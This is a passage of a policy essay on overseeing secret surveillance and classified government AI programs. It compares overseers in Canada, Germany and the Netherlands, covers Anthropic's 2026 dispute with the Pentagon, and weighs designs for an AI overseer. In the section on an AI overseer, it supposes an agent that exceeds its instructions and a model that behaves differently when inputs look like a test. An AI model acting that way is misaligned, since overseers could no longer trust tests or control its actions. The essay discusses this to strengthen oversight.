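Canada gives advance approval and later review to separate bodies. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, rules on certain plans before the agencies carry them out. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines what the agencies have done. NSIRA can follow a case from one department to another, whether or not it concerns terrorism, and can see almost any document except cabinet secrets.

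Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews authorizations that each cover a broad set of activities, such as a year of foreign intelligence collection. The authorizations last up to 12 months and take effect only if he approves them, as the Canadian intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra explains in *What the overseer saw* (2026). In 2025 he received 14 authorizations, the most since the office began in 2019. He approved 13 in full and one in part (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament*, 2026).

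The partial refusal concerned a new class of acts that would otherwise be illegal. The minister had not explained how some of them would comply with the statute's limits, or how they might affect universities, the press and democratic institutions. The commissioner, Simon Noël, also attached 33 remarks to his decisions that year, raising concerns about activities he still approved. One earlier recommendation led the government to improve its warnings to users of federal computer systems that it may collect their personal information for cybersecurity.

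Noël must give written reasons, but he decides only whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, based on the record the agency has assembled. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner met every deadline in 2024–25 and needed only the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff and about C$1.6 million to review the authorizations, according to its *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report*. Wark, in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, approves of this modest role and thinks the office doesn't need to investigate further. But a commissioner who checks only the reasoning will miss a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the file, so Canada depends on its second body to find one.

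An earlier case shows how the second body can help. In 2016 Noël, then a judge of the Federal Court, ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had for about ten years illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. The service had not properly told the court, which approves its warrants, about the practice. The committee that reviewed the service before NSIRA had drawn attention to it in a public report.

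### Germany: a court sets the minimum

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution protects the private communications of foreigners abroad, and that oversight of their surveillance by the BND, the foreign intelligence service, was too weak. The ruling required a court-like independent body with the power to stop surveillance, as well as officials who could check any part of the process on their own initiative. The overseers needed their own budget and staff, and the BND could not withhold files from them merely because a foreign partner had supplied the information.

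Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Six members with experience as senior federal judges decide whether surveillance measures are lawful, and a second branch checks how the BND carries them out. The Council can therefore refuse measures, as the FISA Court can, and has something like the Board's power to investigate. It reports mainly to a parliamentary panel that meets in secret, so outsiders can judge its legal powers more easily than its results.

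The BND cited the new Council when it refused to show another overseer, the federal data protection commissioner, the orders behind some of its operations. It argued that only the Council could review them, and the Chancellery, the head of government's office, took its side. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the commissioner could not sue for access, according to heise's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. Her only remedy is to object, which she had already tried.

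Critics have argued about the Council's reach from the start. In 2023 and 2024, the Berlin think tank interface published analyses calling for a wider mandate and pointing to gaps in the control of military intelligence. A government draft of July 2026 would bring the supervision of the intelligence services together in the Council. It would also greatly expand the services' powers, as the civil-liberties group GFF objected in its *Stellungnahme Entwurf Reform Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026). Even a stronger Council might therefore face more surveillance than it can oversee.

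### The Netherlands: a board that often refuses

The TIB, the Dutch board that rules on surveillance before it starts, has two members with long judicial experience and one technical expert. It reviews permissions that a minister has granted to the civilian or military intelligence service, and its decisions are binding. In 2025 the TIB found 206 of 4,615 permissions unlawful, or 4.5 percent, up from 3.6 percent the year before.

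Many of these refusals were about paperwork. The board thought the civilian service could have avoided more than a quarter of its refusals, and the military service about 15 percent, by taking more care. The civilian service had cut back its internal legal checks, which probably explains part of the increase. Other refusals involved disagreement over whether the services could monitor people or companies that were no threat themselves but might have information about someone who was. The board allows this in some cases, but far less often than the services would like.

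The board accepted nearly 70 percent of the refused requests after the services revised them, for example to put fewer people under surveillance. That left 60 requests, or 1.3 percent of the total, which the services dropped or the board refused again.

The agencies had complained for years that waiting for permission slowed their work against foreign hackers, who can move to a new server within hours. Parliament responded with the Temporary Act, which took effect in July 2024 and covers investigations of countries with offensive hacking programs. The Act replaced some of the TIB's advance review with supervision during and after an operation by the CTIVD, a second Dutch overseer, which can give binding orders in these cases. It also let ministers appeal the TIB's refusals to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned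 in 2022 in protest at the plan for the Act.

The TIB now decides about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's approval, and TIB (2025) reported no backlog for 2024 either. A week may be too long when a hacker is changing servers, but in an emergency the services can start with the minister's oral permission. They did so in only 2.9 percent of cases in 2025. If the TIB later finds the permission unlawful, the services may have to destroy everything they collected.

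The reform has also made some decisions slower. Because a minister can now appeal, the board has to set out every legal point when it refuses a request, which takes time for an organization of 17 people. The services used the Act for just 70 requests in 2025, and the board thinks it is too early to judge the results.

The first appeal showed that an overseer can also make factual mistakes that disadvantage an agency. The board had refused a request from the military service, but the Council of State annulled that decision in May 2025 because the board had misunderstood how far the minister's permission went and how the service would reduce the data it collected.

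Even this strict board avoids stopping operations that are already running. In one case it expected to refuse to renew a years-long operation, but feared that a break during an appeal would harm national security. It suggested that the service submit another request under the ordinary law, and approved that request at once. This was probably sensible, since the ordinary law has stricter rules, but the board helped the service escape the effect of a refusal.

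The board has been similarly patient with the interception of internet cables, which mostly collects data about people whom the services will never investigate. It wrote that the amount of data was out of proportion to the useful information produced so far. It considers this when the services ask for renewals, but in 2025 they intercepted traffic at more points and for more investigations. In 2009, Judge Walton had the same doubts about the NSA's collection of phone records and also let it continue.

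### Why refusal rates mislead

The newest figures make the Dutch board look about 25 times as strict as the British judges:

| | Britain, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Netherlands, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 7,200, police included | 14 | 4,615 |
| Refused | 13 (0.2%) | 1, in part | 206 (4.5%) |
| Usual length of an approval | Six months | Up to a year | Three months |
| Errors after approval | 333 at the intelligence agencies, none "serious" | Not the commissioner's task | Not the TIB's task |

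Much of the gap comes from how each country counts. If a British judge has doubts and the applicant revises the request, it usually counts as one approval. If the Dutch board refuses a request and approves the revision, that counts as one refusal and one approval. Adding the 93 British queries to the 13 refusals would raise the British rate to at most 1.5 percent. Counting only the Dutch requests that never succeeded would lower the Dutch rate to 1.3 percent. (These aren't the same measure either, since most of the British queries ended in approval.)

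The requests also differ. A Dutch operation that runs for two years comes before the board about eight times, while one Canadian authorization can cover thousands of people's messages for a year. Noël's legal test is whether a minister's conclusions were reasonable, while the Dutch board judges for itself whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A low rejection rate can also mean that an agency's lawyers stop bad requests before they reach the overseer, as it can at the FISA Court.

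### What finds more, and what persists

The evidence from abroad most strongly supports inspection by an overseer that can choose what to examine. Through such inspections, IPCO learned of the missing devices and Canada's review committee found the illegally kept data. A second approval before surveillance begins can narrow a request, as it often does in the Netherlands, but it didn't reveal how MI5 was storing its data.

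Technical knowledge can also help overseers notice what an application leaves out, as the FISA Court's judges failed to do in the Carter Page case. In 2025, Dutch military intelligence asked for permission to hack a target without describing the specific technical risks. The board already knew of such risks, and it refused because the minister could not have weighed them properly. The Dutch government now plans a law, expected in 2028, that would combine approval, inspection and complaints in a single body, so that the people who approve an operation can also learn how it turned out.

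None of this makes an overseer fully independent of the government. IPCO inspects the Home Office, but the Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025–26. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. The Prime Minister decides, after consulting IPCO, whether to publish its annual report in full. The report for 2024 reached Parliament almost five months after Leveson submitted it.

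An agency can also mislead its inspectors. MI5 said in sworn evidence that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a neo-Nazi accused of attacking his partner was its informant. But one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was, and three courts received the false version (AP (2026)). IPCO's deputy commissioner later found serious and systemic failures at MI5 (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). MI5 had also given false information to IPCO, which then rewrote its own report on the agent (BBC, *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*). The journalist knew what the officer had told him, but most secret operations have no such outside witness.

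## What an overseer of classified AI programs would have to examine

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and the court papers give an unusually detailed public account of how the government uses a commercial AI system for secret work. They describe who tests the system, who can read what officials type into it, and what records it keeps. An overseer would need the same information about any classified AI program. How easily the overseer could get it would depend on who built the system and why the work is secret.

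### Three kinds of classified AI program

The best-documented kind is an agency's use of a commercial model on a classified network. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, software trained on text that can answer questions and, if connected to other programs, carry out tasks on its own. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The public knows very little about what these agencies use Claude for.

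The government also tests AI in secret, or plans to, under a White House order of June 2, 2026 that requires classified cyber tests. Later that month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for a test range for national-security uses of AI and allowed agencies to develop their own systems. No results of the classified tests appear to be public, nor does any confirmed case of an agency secretly building an advanced model from scratch.

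The government could also decide to classify a private developer's work, though no example is public and the law limits its power to do so. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so an official can't ordinarily declare a company's own research secret. Exceptions include a law that lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. A company might also become subject to secrecy restrictions by cooperating with the government. The June memorandum offers willing developers shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking their models and joint security research, and a developer that accepts may be unable to discuss some of what it learns about its own product.

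The closest public event to a forced takeover came in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions. Doing so would have compelled the company to work for the government but would not by itself have made its research secret.

An overseer could learn a good deal about Claude Gov by testing Claude's commercial versions, but a model built inside an agency may have no public counterpart to test. If the government classified a company's work, the employees who understood it best could no longer discuss it with outsiders.

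### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI makes secret programs harder to check in a way that security clearances can't fix. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy of national-security decisions, and the inner one is the AI system, whose workings even its makers don't fully understand.

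She starts from the fact that the public can't examine secret programs and has to rely on a few people who can, such as members of Congress, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general. They work largely by asking officials what they did and why. An official who relied on an AI system may have no good answer, because nobody can fully trace how the system got from its input to its output. A judge with every clearance could therefore examine the secret program and still be unable to tell whether a decision was justified.

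*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the consequences that Deeks expects. Government lawyers will struggle to trace a system's training data, especially if a contractor trained it, and so will struggle to judge whether an operation that depends on the system is legal. Members of Congress may not know whether an AI system helped to produce an intelligence report, how much autonomy a weapon had or why it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Many of them may not want to know, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

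The history of the FISA Court supports the claim that overseers depend on the reasons officials give. When Justice Department lawyers check an FBI search, they may ask the analyst what he expected to find. They learn almost nothing if he answers that an AI system recommended the search.

But several of these examples have little to do with the inner box. An agency can record whether an analyst used AI to write a report, and how much autonomy is built into a weapon. Training data may be hard to trace because a contractor kept poor records or won't share them. Better record-keeping would solve these problems even if the models remained as opaque as they are now. Agencies can also fail to understand ordinary software, as the NSA did with its alert list.

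An overseer can also sometimes judge a system without seeing inside it. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag suspicious messages, and a reviewer wonders whether it is biased against Arabic names. She can take 500 messages, change only the names, run both sets through a copy of the model and compare the number of flags. She couldn't run the same test on a human analyst who made the decisions last March. The Pentagon already evaluates Claude models partly by comparing their responses to realistic prompts with people's responses.

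The inner box is a more serious obstacle when an overseer has to judge a single decision. A test might show that the model is right in 95 percent of cases, but it can't show whether a particular person the model flagged is among the other 5 percent. FISA requires the judge to have reasons for suspecting a particular person, and an average is a poor substitute for them. Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to try. Deeks's argument is therefore stronger for individual targets than for a program as a whole, which an overseer with the right access could learn a lot about.

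### From a wiretap order to an AI system

A FISA judge who approves a wiretap knows whom the FBI will listen to, on which phone and for how long. If an agency instead wanted a language model to read the messages of Section 702 targets and suggest whom an analyst should look at next, the reviewer would have to approve the tool before anyone knew whom its thousands of suggestions would be about.

An overseer would have to approve a particular use of a model rather than the model alone, since the same model can summarize newspapers or help choose targets for an attack. The approval would have to cover the model's instructions, the data it can search, the actions it can take without a person's permission, and the person who checks its suggestions. This review would resemble the FISA Court's yearly review of Section 702 more than a wiretap order.

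The approval would also go out of date differently, when a new model replaces the one the overseer reviewed. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Claude models that the Pentagon deploys don't change on their own, and Anthropic can't alter them or shut them off. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change a model after a reviewer has approved it, which is a common worry about suppliers. It has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

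A test result for one of these models therefore stays valid only until the agency replaces the model, which may happen soon. The June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay." The Board's review of the phone-records program took a little over seven months. If an agency changed models every four months, a review of that length would describe a system the agency had already retired. The instructions, data and tools around a model can also change while the model stays the same, and an addition as small as the FBI's search filter can matter.

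In a wiretap case, most of the evidence is in the agency's files. With a commercial AI system, several organizations hold different parts of it. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. A cloud company or defense contractor may run the computers. The agency knows what its officials asked. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so if Claude Gov gave dangerous advice, the company that understood the model best might never hear about it, and the officials who received the advice might not be able to explain it. An overseer would need access to all of them, including the private organizations, which the Board can't subpoena on its own.

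The reviewer would then need logs. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that gives prompts risk scores and records them, although Anthropic can't read the scores and the feature can't block anything. The scores could help the reviewer decide where to look. To reconstruct a decision, the reviewer would also need the full prompt and response, the model version, the documents the model retrieved, any action it took, and what the official did with the result.

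Even complete logs might not show what matters if the agency labels events badly. If an analyst asks a model about a hacker in Minsk and the model retrieves the messages of a dentist in Denver to answer, the FISA Court might count that as a search for the dentist, given its reported ruling on search filters. If the agency disagreed, its audits would miss the search.

A judge can assess probable cause with ordinary legal training. Reviewing a classified AI model would take someone who can design tests and interpret the results, someone who knows the intelligence work well enough to recognize a bad answer, and a lawyer to decide whether the agency may use the model for its intended purpose. The Dutch board that approves surveillance has one technical expert among its three members, and a board overseeing AI might need at least that much technical expertise.

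### The rules of October 2024

Until recently, AI in national security was subject to fairly detailed rules that the government had written itself. President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 came with a framework that banned some uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from the critical steps in a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

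Other uses counted as "high impact" because they could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems and assess their risks, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements, for instance if they would block critical operations. Each agency had to inventory its high-impact systems every year. The officials who oversaw AI had to report annually to the head of their agency and publish an unclassified version of the report where practicable.

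An outside overseer could have started with the inventories, since it's difficult to ask about a system without knowing it exists. But Patel notes that the public had no right to see them. She adds that the civil-liberties offices the memorandum relied on had historically lacked the access and resources to do their work. The chief AI officers had to promote AI as well as police it, so the person who decided on a waiver might also be responsible for getting the system into use.

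A separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who decides what it means. It also doesn't establish who is responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon violates the laws of war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both the government's own rules and Anthropic's contract terms limited what the military could do with Claude. The contract terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025, during talks over a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered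 officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

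The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government, rather than its suppliers, should set the limits. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier with different opinions could impose different limits. But a "lawful" standard is only as strict as the government's reading of the law, and in a secret program there may be nobody to dispute that reading, as the history of the NSA's phone-records program shows.

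Anthropic's restrictions would also have been a weak check even if the Pentagon had accepted them. They were only a promise in a contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

The negotiations broke down on February 27, 2026. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, and formally did so on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

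### Two courts and one black box

The government had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged those actions in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she examined its evidence, which consisted mainly of a four-page memo by Michael. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time she ruled, nobody disputed that the company had no access to the models it had delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

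On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved statutory ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. It relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused requests from researchers at a federal agency. The researchers were using the commercial version, and Judge Lin had found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

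The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Judge Lin covers only the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit held that the other law requires no bad intent, so it was enough that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that both laws require malice.

The two courts also treated uncertainty about the model differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas questioned at a May hearing whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth. If nobody can prove how a model will behave, a judge may find almost any fear about it reasonable. Judge Lin focused on whether Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered, which ordinary evidence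 could establish. The government dropped its claim of such access in the Washington case too, but the majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the critical account in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Deeks worries mainly that opacity will stop overseers from understanding what the executive does. The D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that opacity can also persuade judges to defer to the executive about danger and even about the law. That was an ordinary case with a well-funded opponent and a largely public record. Judges on a secret court that usually hears only the government would presumably be more tempted to defer.

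On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request and called the designation a pretext. They warned that developers would avoid adding safeguards if they could be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

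### The rules since June 2026

While the lawsuits were under way, President Trump replaced the 2024 rules. His June memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which removes the list of banned uses, the required inventories and the waiver system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates."

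The new memorandum is much less specific about what agencies may not do. They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and they must respect the Constitution and privacy law. Existing law already required most of this. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it gives no role to Congress, inspectors general, the courts or the Board, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

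The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. The Next Web reported in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* that Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded hearings.

The memorandum does contain some provisions an overseer could use. It requires agencies to test their AI systems and to ensure that they are "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them. An agency can hardly do this without keeping records. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This takes away a supplier's power to cut off an agency that misuses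 its product. But if agencies keep proper records of the changes they approve, an inspector could find out which version of a system was running on a given day.

Under the 2024 rules, a waiver allowed an agency to use a risky system without the usual precautions. The new memorandum's waivers instead let an agency keep using a company that the White House wants to exclude. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head may make exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

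The President signed the memorandum before much of the detail was written. He gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, with reporting requirements, and to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A classified annex was due at the same time. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex restores some of the old bans or permits things that the public text seems to forbid. An overseer without access to the annex could not know all the rules it was supposed to check compliance with.

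The NSA's director helps write the standard methods for testing national-security AI, decides which commercial models are powerful enough for the classified tests and, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, manages the security of national-security systems across the government. There is good reason to involve the NSA, because it employs people who understand these systems. But it also uses AI, so it would partly be checking its own programs by its own standards.

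### Who could check these programs now

No existing body can follow a classified AI system all the way from its training by a company to an official's decision.

| Body | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Programs of their own agency | Work under the agency's head; the President can dismiss them |
| Congress's intelligence committees | Secret intelligence programs | Depend largely on what agencies report |
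| The Board | Counterterrorism programs | One member, no quorum |
| FISA Court | AI used in surveillance that it approves | Relies on the government's account |
| Agency privacy officers and chief AI officers | Their own agency's uses of AI | Work for the agency; chief AI officers also promote AI |
| Federal AI testing staff | How models behave in tests | Part of the executive; tests don't show how officials use a model |
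| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies that agreed to it | The accord is voluntary and covers companies, not agencies |

Inspectors general are probably in the best position to examine classified AI programs, because they can compare what officials say with an agency's own files, as the Justice Department's inspector general did in the Carter Page case. An inspector general could ask the Pentagon for the prompts that Anthropic can't see. But the Secretary of Defense can halt an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national-security grounds if he gives Congress his reasons. Auditors also may not know how to test an AI model.

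The intelligence committees can demand briefings, but they have to know what to ask. Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate AI systems. She also points out that Congress's usual notification rules assume separate events, such as a covert operation or the start of hostilities, while an AI system that supports commanders may run day and night. The Anthropic dispute is a small example of how little a required notice can contain. The law required Hegseth to find that no milder measure would do before he designated the company. His letters notifying several congressional committees did not describe any milder measure that the Pentagon had considered.

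The Board has looked at one relevant technology, the facial recognition that the Transportation Security Administration uses at airports. The Board could examine a model that helps draw up a terrorist watchlist, but probably not one that chooses targets in a war with another country.

The FISA Court's role depends on how much information it demands from the government. Deeks expects it to ask about the training data and error rates of AI systems behind an application to spy on a particular person. Patel isn't sure it would. The court's record gives some support to both views. Its judges question the FBI's claims, but they have usually learned about the agencies' search tools from the government. If an application doesn't mention that a model picked out the target, the judge has no obvious reason to ask about error rates. AI that has nothing to do with surveillance, such as a system for planning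 air strikes, never comes before the court.

Federal testing staff have more of the right skills, but a test before deployment can't show what an official will do with a model afterwards. Intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in testing advanced models because of cybersecurity and national security risks, according to the *Washington Post*, as cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. A larger role for them would bring more knowledge of real threats into the tests and probably make more of the results secret.

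The newest checks come from an accord that leading AI companies accepted at the White House on September 29, 2026, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and regular discussions on safety standards. An auditor could usefully examine how a company trains and tests its models, and whether it reports problems honestly. But a company can show its auditor only what it can see itself. An audit of Anthropic could not have uncovered how the Pentagon was using Claude, since Anthropic didn't have the prompts. For a classified contract, the auditor would also need a clearance and the agency's agreement that he had a need to know.

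### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Trump had just ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, so the task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. It deals with AI in general, not only systems more capable than people.

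Trump's announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, said the Force would aim to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organizations. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relying partly on Reuters, adds that the Force will review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law.

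This published mandate does not task the Force with inspecting agencies' own classified AI. The Force could still improve oversight indirectly, since a good incident-reporting system would give inspectors a starting point. Clayton also has access to more secret programs than almost anyone outside the White House, and he has the authority to bring the intelligence agencies together on common rules.

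But the Force is not independent of the programs an overseer would have to examine. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, Outlook India notes. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies, which use AI in secret, and his office is responsible for publishing the FISA Court opinion that was due in September. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the Force's other leaders as the chairman of the FTC, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." He may be right, but that priority gives him a reason to be impatient with reviews that slow a program down.

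## Whether an AI overseer could do better

The most detailed plan for an overseer of classified AI is based on the Board. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposes either expanding the Board's remit or creating a new authority to cover every AI system that agencies use for national security. The overseer's members would work full-time, and their qualifications should include expertise in machine learning. They could examine a system's model, training data and test results. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell them about the systems it used or planned to use. They could recommend that an agency stop using a system but couldn't order it to.

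Members of Congress have since proposed bodies with more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it.

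These bills deal mainly with companies. An agency that adapts a model for secret use may never release it, so a rule about releases could miss the systems that are hardest to check. The President also opposes binding rules on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks narrower measures might get enough support, such as requiring companies to report AI incidents to Congress.

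Even if Congress created a strong AI overseer, it could repeat the failures of the FISA Court and the Board.

### Checking without waiting to be told

Both bodies learned of most violations from the agencies that committed them. An AI overseer could depend less on the agencies' own reports, because software can keep complete records of how officials use it.

The overseer needs these records before anyone can alter them, so an agency's system could send a copy of each entry, as soon as it is written, to storage that the overseer controls. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so the codes would no longer match if someone later deleted or altered an entry. Inspectors could then choose their own samples. With such access to the NSA's phone-records system, an inspector could have caught the alert-list violations years before the government reported them.

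An overseer with a copy of the model can also repeat a test as often as needed. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions in 3 percent of operations. If the tests are independent of each other and resemble real work, a reviewer who runs 20 of them has about a 54 percent chance of seeing no violations (0.97 to the 20th power). With 200 tests, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

But the tests may not resemble real work. The agency knows its operations much better than an outsider does, and a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Inspectors can make the tests more realistic by building them from officials' logged requests.

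An overseer cannot use logs to check a system it has never heard of. The senior official in the Just Security proposal would reduce this problem, but he would still be reporting on his own agency, and he might decide that a new tool was only a feature of an old one. The FBI's search filters escaped the rules in much the same way. Inspectors could check his list against the agency's contracts, payments to cloud companies and use of computing power, because an advanced model is expensive to run and therefore hard to hide from someone who can see the bills.

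The speed of change is a harder problem, since inspectors can't start from scratch with every new model. They would have to rerun a standard set of tests automatically on each version and spend their time on the results that had changed. They could easily miss a danger that none of the standard tests covered.

### Who pays the testers

The Board could hardly do this work with its present resources. At the end of 2023 it had 25 employees and identified only one of them as a technologist, according to Just Security. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $149 million for the Justice Department's inspector general, who oversees only that department.

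Outside testers may be honest and capable, but those hired by a developer also want to be hired again. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, who would have this same incentive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the developers themselves or by firms they choose. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

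Government testers don't depend on the companies, but they do depend on the President, whose administration can influence their work without dismissing anyone. In June 2026, Hickok wrote in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the administration had asked the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that officials at the center, which had since been renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

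An AI overseer would therefore need its own testers and funding that didn't depend on Congress's approval each year. Congress could give it a fixed share of what agencies spend on AI, so that its budget grew with its work. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld similar standing funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. A later Congress could still repeal the arrangement.

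Money alone won't produce enough experts. Many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the developers, used to, or hope to. If the overseer refused to hire them, it would lack much of the knowledge it needed. It could require them to sell their shares and bar them from reviewing their former employer's models, but it would still be recruiting from a small group of people who know one another.

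The companies also hold evidence the overseer needs, and some depend on government contracts. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, warned that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Such a company might hesitate to tell an inspector that an agency was misusing its model. Congress could help by requiring companies to hand over their test results and safety warnings, since an agency would find it harder to punish a company for obeying the law than for volunteering the information.

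### An opponent with a permanent seat

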